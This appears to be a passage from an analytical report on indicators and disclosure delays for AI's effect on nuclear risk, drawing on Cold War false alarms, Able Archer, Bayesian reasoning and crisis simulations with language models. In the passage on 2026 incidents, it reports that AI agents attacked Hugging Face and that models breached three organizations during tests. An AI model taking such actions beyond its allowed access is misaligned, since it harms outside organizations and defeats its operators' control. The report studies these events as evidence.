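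The evidence would favor stability if newer models recommended nuclear threats and strikes no more often than experts, gave consistent answers across wordings and languages, and left experts no more likely to escalate. It would point to instability if the models' recommendations became more aggressive or less predictable and people followed them. A very low rate of nuclear recommendations could also be a bad sign, because it might tempt opponents to escalate against a government known to rely on the model. In Payne's open-ended games, opponents learned that GPT-5.2 would not respond forcefully and escalated against it.

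### How soon a change would show

If the scenarios and programs were ready, organizers could test a new model within days of its release. The full benchmark requires fewer than 48,000 answers per model, and computers can collect many of them at once. Studies so far have been slower. Touchent's paper appeared about five months after his experiments, and the benchmark published in August tested GPT-5.2, which Payne had already used by February.

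Quick simulation results would show that a public model had changed, but that change could come long before any change in nuclear risk or have no effect on it. Analysts would still have to find out whether a government uses the model to advise people involved in nuclear decisions. If a military adapted a model using secret documents, only people with access could test that version, and outsiders might never see the results.

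## How soon a problem would become visible, and how to combine the evidence

Researchers can test a new language model within days of its release, but if officers in a warning center stopped checking their software today, the public might not find out for decades. Such delays affect how much an analyst can conclude from reassuring evidence or from a lack of evidence.

An indicator's reaction time depends on four things:

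- The change occurs, often gradually. Officers may take months to get out of the habit of checking a program's output.
- Someone inside the system notices.
- Outsiders learn of it.
- Enough cases accumulate to rule out chance.

The time needed to collect enough cases and the delay in disclosing them don't always add up, because cases can accumulate before they are disclosed. Suppose serious false alarms double from one to two a year, which takes about nine years of cases to establish. If the government reveals each alarm one year late, outsiders can detect the doubling after ten years; if it reveals each alarm eight years late, they need 17. If it releases nothing for 30 years and then opens the whole log, they can detect the doubling in year 30 because the log already contains enough cases.

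### How long insiders took to notice

In November 1983 NATO practiced its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Leonard Perroots, an American general in charge of air force intelligence in Europe, saw signs that Soviet forces were going on alert and decided not to raise American readiness. He later wrote in a memo, published by the National Security Archive, that a Soviet air army had made "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons".

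Perroots noticed the alert as it happened, but his government took much longer to assess it. An American intelligence estimate of May 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict. A month later the CIA director sent President Reagan a list of warning signs from the period. Reagan was surprised and called them "really scary". In February 1990 a presidential advisory board with access to all the American intelligence files found that the 1984 estimates had been overconfident and understated the risk, according to the National Security Archive (2015).

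The same could happen with warning software. Officers on a night shift might know that a program is unreliable years before their commanders accept that it is.

### How long the public waited

The dates on which past incidents became public give a rough measure of the next delay.

| Incident | First public account | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| US computer alarm, November 9, 1979 | Press, November 11, 1979 | 2 days |
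| Minor US alarm, May 28, 1980 | Declassified memo, March 2012 | Almost 32 years |
| US computer alarm, June 3, 1980 | Press, June 6, 1980 | 3 days |
| Soviet satellite alarm, September 26, 1983 | The 1990s | At least 6 years |
| Able Archer war scare, November 1983 | A book on Soviet defectors, 1988 | About 5 years |
| Norwegian rocket, January 25, 1995 | President Yeltsin, January 26, 1995 | 1 day |

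Visible reactions helped expose the American alarms of November 1979 and June 1980; in 1979, many people knew that aircraft had taken off. The alarm of May 28, 1980 was minor, and outsiders learned of it only when the National Security Archive published a memo from the defense secretary to President Carter. Yeltsin revealed the 1995 alert himself when he announced that he had activated his "nuclear football" for the first time. The device connects a Russian president with his military advisers.

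The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983 produced no such visible reaction. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that Soviet satellites watched the edge of the Earth, where a rising missile would stand out against black space. Shortly after midnight in Moscow, the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up so that sunlight reflected off high clouds. The system, which had entered service only the year before, reported several launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, refused to pass the alert to his superiors because he thought nobody would start a war with only five missiles. Few people therefore knew of the alarm, and they worked for a secretive state. The cause is also a warning for AI, because a program trained on the system's first year of data might have had no example of that alignment.

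Even when the press reports an incident quickly, important details may take much longer to emerge. In 1979, sources told the New York Times that the alarm had not been urgent enough to notify top officials. That was untrue, but Robert Gates's memoir, which describes the calls to Brzezinski, was not published until 1996. Hellman notes that Americans learned only in 1992, thirty years after the Cuban missile crisis, that Soviet troops in Cuba had had battlefield nuclear weapons to use against an invasion.

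How soon a problem becomes visible also depends on which agency holds the records. Unredacted (2012), the National Security Archive's blog, complained that the Pentagon was still censoring a memo about the 1980 alarms after 31 years, while the State Department had been very forthcoming about the same events. The government also did not release the advisory board's 1990 report on Able Archer until 2015, though a journalist had revealed its existence in 1991 and the Archive had requested it in 2004.

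Governments can also withdraw information after releasing it. The State Department published Perroots's memo in an official history in 2021, but by November 2025 it had deleted the memo and related records, 15 pages in all, without public notice. The department said it did so because courts had upheld the CIA's refusal to release the original memo. But the National Security Archive points out that the appeals court had said nothing about removing published records.

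Some 2026 incidents with AI agents became public much faster. According to OpenAI's technical report on one incident, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed on July 16 an attack that took place on July 11–13, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. Anadolu Agency reported a longer delay at Anthropic, which disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April.

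Lists like the table above make disclosure look faster than it is, because they leave out incidents that are still secret. Suppose half of all incidents become public within a week and the other half after 30 years. An analyst who studies incidents from the past ten years will find only the half disclosed quickly and conclude that incidents become public within a week.

### When the facts are public but their meaning is not

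More than 40 years after Able Archer, historians still disagree about how dangerous it was. Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* argues that the Soviet leadership never considered a preemptive strike. Miles points out that the claim of a near-war rests largely on one KGB defector, Oleg Gordievsky, and that historians who have used archives from former Warsaw Pact countries tend to be the most skeptical. He quotes Yuri Andropov, who became Soviet leader in 1982, saying in July 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but "not willing to start a war".

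A 1984 article from the Soviet General Staff, however, said NATO's exercises the previous year had been hard to distinguish from preparations for an attack, according to the National Security Archive (2018). This supports the view that Soviet officers were worried, but it does not show that their leaders were close to launching. The evidence that some Soviet air units went on an unusual alert is much stronger than the evidence that the leadership nearly started a war.

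It is also uncertain how dangerous the Norwegian rocket incident was. Forden writes that Russia was briefly poised to launch a full-scale attack, but he thinks Yeltsin's display must have shown no massive incoming attack, because Russian satellites still covered the American missile fields around the clock. Both could be true, since Russian forces could have been ready to fire while Yeltsin had good reason not to.

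### Expert judgment

Experts can forecast the risk within weeks, without waiting for archives to open. But a forecast is an indirect indicator because it measures what experts believe about the risk, and they may all be wrong in the same way.

Hellman's estimate of about 1 percent a year comes from assigning probabilities to near misses. In the Cuban missile crisis, for instance, one of the two Soviet officers involved reportedly wanted to fire a submarine's nuclear torpedo, so Hellman considers around 25 percent a reasonable estimate of the chance that it would be used. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) mentions another account, in which the submarine never came close to launching. If the chance was 1 percent rather than 25 percent, that path to war was 25 times less likely. Hellman claims only a rough order of magnitude, which is appropriate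 given how uncertain such inputs are.

Baum and colleagues identified 14 ways in which a nuclear war could start and collected 60 historical incidents that might have led to one. They chose not to calculate the probability of nuclear war because it would have required too much guesswork, including about how close each incident came to war. Some specialists argue that many incidents came quite close, while others argue that none has come close since the Second World War. Baum and colleagues also found few earlier attempts to quantify the probability, one of which was a survey of the general public.

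Past accuracy is little help in choosing between forecasters, because ten years of peace are almost as likely if the yearly risk is 2 percent as if it is 1 percent. An analyst who starts by giving equal weight to two forecasters, one with each estimate, should raise the more optimistic one's weight only from 50 to 52.5 percent after ten peaceful years.

Because experts differ so much about the overall risk, a survey about AI should ask each of them to estimate both the current risk and the risk if no state used AI in or around its nuclear forces. One might answer 0.2 and 0.1 percent, and another 3 and 2 percent. They disagree by a factor of at least 15 about the level of risk, but both think AI is adding to it. If organizers averaged the whole group each year, a change in who answered could easily hide that agreement. It would be better to ask the same people every year and track how each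 person's two estimates change.

Such a survey could also include forecasts that can be checked soon, such as whether a government will confirm within two years that it uses machine learning in missile warning. Accurate forecasts would show that an expert follows the field well, but not that she can judge the chance of war. Experts also read the same reports and talk to one another, so 50 similar forecasts may contain little more information than five.

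RAND Europe concluded in a report for the British Foreign Office that "the current balance of trends is potentially destabilising". *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems*, published on September 29, 2026, examined command and control of non-nuclear forces and ways to disrupt an opponent's command, such as cyberattacks and jamming.

AI and better sensors can help commanders decide, and a command system spread over many sites is harder to destroy, which strengthens deterrence. But RAND thinks reliance on commercial satellites and cloud services, automation that people cannot follow, and pressure to decide faster may outweigh these benefits. It adds that doubts about surviving an attack could encourage a first strike.

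The finding is useful evidence about the direction of these trends, but it is hedged and does not isolate the effect of AI. An undersea cable, for example, can be a weak point whether or not any software uses machine learning. The finding is also compatible with Horowitz's view that nobody yet has the evidence to measure AI's effect on nuclear stability, because trends can look dangerous before anyone has observed harm.

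### Combining weak evidence

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine several indicators. For each observation, an analyst estimates how likely it would be if AI were adding to nuclear risk, and divides that by how likely it would be otherwise. The result is the likelihood ratio, r. If the observations are independent, she multiplies her starting odds by all the ratios:

new odds = old odds × r₁ × r₂ × r₃

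Suppose an analyst starts with a 50% probability that AI is adding to the risk of nuclear war. She then observes that two nuclear powers have adopted faster launch plans, that they refuse more of each other's hotline calls, and that experts have raised their forecasts of nuclear war. The table gives the chance of each observation when relations between the two powers are good and when they are bad. All the numbers are invented.

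| Observation | Good relations, AI not adding to risk | Good relations, AI adding | Bad relations, AI not adding | Bad relations, AI adding | Overall ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster launch plans | 10% | 30% | 50% | 60% | 45/30 = 1.5 |
| More refused calls | 10% | 20% | 70% | 80% | 50/40 = 1.25 |
| Higher expert forecasts | 10% | 50% | 50% | 70% | 60/30 = 2 |

The overall ratios are based on the assumption that good and bad relations are equally likely, whatever AI is doing. Their product is 1.5 × 1.25 × 2 = 3.75, so the analyst would conclude there is a 79 percent chance that AI is adding to the risk.

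That is too high, because the observations are not independent. Bad relations make all three more likely, so once she has seen faster launch plans, refused calls should surprise her less. She needs the chance of seeing all three together:

- if AI is adding to the risk: ½ × (0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5) + ½ × (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.183
- if it is not: ½ × (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) + ½ × (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.088

The combined ratio is about 2.1 rather than 3.75, and her estimate falls to 68 percent. If she knows relations are bad, the ratio is 0.336/0.175, or 1.92, and the estimate is 66 percent. But if she knows relations are good, the same three observations have a ratio of 0.03/0.001, or 30, and her estimate should be 97 percent. Warning signs between states on good terms are therefore much stronger evidence about AI, though they will be rarer.

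This correction can go too far. If fear of an opponent's AI helped worsen relations, treating bad relations as a separate cause hides part of AI's effect. An analyst would need to know why relations worsened, but governments seldom give a single honest reason.

Fischer (1997), in *A Cold War Conundrum*, describes Operation RYAN, which Soviet intelligence began in 1981 to detect preparations for an American nuclear attack. It relied on a long list of weak indicators. Officers in London had to look for lights burning late in government offices, unusual slaughter of cattle, and rising prices at blood banks, even though British donors give blood without pay. Lights burning late are nearly as likely during a budget dispute as before a war, so their likelihood ratio is close to one. A single political crisis could also keep many offices open at once, and an observer who counted each lit window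 as separate evidence would become far too confident. Moscow did not cancel the operation until November 1991. Its influence on Soviet leaders is disputed, since Miles considers it to have been little more than a research project in 1983.

The absence of reported problems is also evidence of safety, but it is weak evidence when problems take a long time to become public. Suppose that a dangerous fault in warning software would have a 20 percent chance of becoming public within five years. The chance of seeing no report in that time is 80 percent if there is a fault and 100 percent if there is none, so five years without a report gives a likelihood ratio of 0.8 for a fault. An analyst who started at 50 percent should still put the chance of a fault at 44 percent.

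### The indicators compared

| Indicator | What is seen | Who sees it | Reaction time | Main ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI adoption | Contracts, tests, official statements | Public in part; officials in full | 1–3 years outside nuclear command; 5–10 or more inside it | Use alone does not show whether risk rose or fell |
| False alarms | Number, severity and time to resolve | Warning officers | Days to decades per case; about 9 years of cases to detect a doubling of serious alarms | Fewer alarms may mean better software or missed attacks |
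| Temporary alerts | Aircraft, submarines and missile units preparing or moving | Rival intelligence; often the public | Hours to days | Exercise, signal or fear |
| Launch postures | Silos, radars, patrols, doctrine | Governments; satellite analysts | 2–5 years; longer for secret orders | Many causes besides AI |
| Crisis communication | Calls answered, refused or missed | The two governments | Days for a refusal; decades for most contents | More calls may mean more crises or better handling |
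| Agreements | Pledges, votes, inspections | Public | Same day for a pledge; 10 years or more for a hidden breach | Signing costs little |
| Games with human players | Errors caught, alerts ordered, launches | Researchers | About 15 months for a large effect; 4 years for a trend | Nobody faces a real war |
| Crises simulated with language models | The models' recommendations | Anyone with access to the model | Days after release | Leaders may never use the model |
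| Expert forecasts | Stated probabilities | Survey organizers, then the public | Weeks to months | Shared sources and shared mistakes |

Simulations and forecasts are the fastest indicators that do not depend on a real crisis, but they are also among the least direct. False alarms are better evidence of the risk of a mistaken launch, but the people who record them work in secret. Hiring more outside analysts would do little to reduce that secrecy, so the largest improvements would have to come from governments.

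### What governments could release sooner

The American response to the 1980 alarms shows that a government can explain a failure quickly. The chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee requested an investigation on June 20, and Hart and Goldwater delivered classified and public versions of their report on October 9. Congress's auditor, GAO, published its own account of the causes and repairs the following May. A report on a failure in AI software could likewise put the cause and remedy in a public version and the sensor details in a classified one.

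Governments could also publish yearly totals of serious and minor alarms, along with the dates of major changes in software and in the rules for calling a conference. Publishing the figures a year late would make them less useful to an attacker. Analysts would still have to wait for enough serious alarms to accumulate, but they could start counting. Officials may worry about how allies would react to a bad year. When the United States had to explain the 1979 alarm, it was also trying to persuade NATO members to accept new nuclear missiles, and the State Department worried that Moscow would use the incident to cast doubt on American control of its weapons.

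Some information would be more useful to a rival than to the public. After the 1979 false alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote secretly to President Carter on November 14 to express his deep concern. American officials briefed their NATO allies on November 28 but did not answer Moscow until December 4. Their reply called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable", wording that a senior State Department adviser thought gratuitously insulting. In a standard confidential report, sent within days, the United States could have told Moscow what had gone wrong, which forces had moved and when they had stood down. For an incident involving AI software, the report could also cover whether officers had overruled the software and whether it was still in use.

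Sharing live warning data is less promising. The Clinton administration proposed a joint center in Moscow where Americans and Russians would exchange such data. Forden objects that Russia would never trust the United States to report its own attack, so Russia would be least likely to believe the data during a possible attack, when they mattered most. A report sent after an incident is less vulnerable to this problem because nobody has to decide within minutes whether to believe it.

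Insiders would notice problems sooner if an independent group with security clearances reviewed alarms and overrides every year. The advisory board that examined Able Archer held more than 75 interviews, but it began work only after Perroots complained on his retirement in 1989. A permanent group could have started within months of the exercise. Without describing specific errors, it could publish a short judgment, such as that officers caught fewer software errors than the year before. Its members would need the freedom to criticize the commands they depend on for access.

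RAND considers informal steps such as shared research, joint experiments and crisis channels more feasible than binding treaties or independent oversight. If so, a private exchange of incident reports between two governments might come sooner than a permanent review body.

A government that refuses to release its alarm log now could publish a hash of it each year, which would no longer match if anyone altered the log. When the government released the log ten or twenty years later, historians could check that nobody had deleted an embarrassing alarm after the hash was published. The hash would reveal nothing about the sensors, but historians could not use it to tell whether officers had recorded every alarm.
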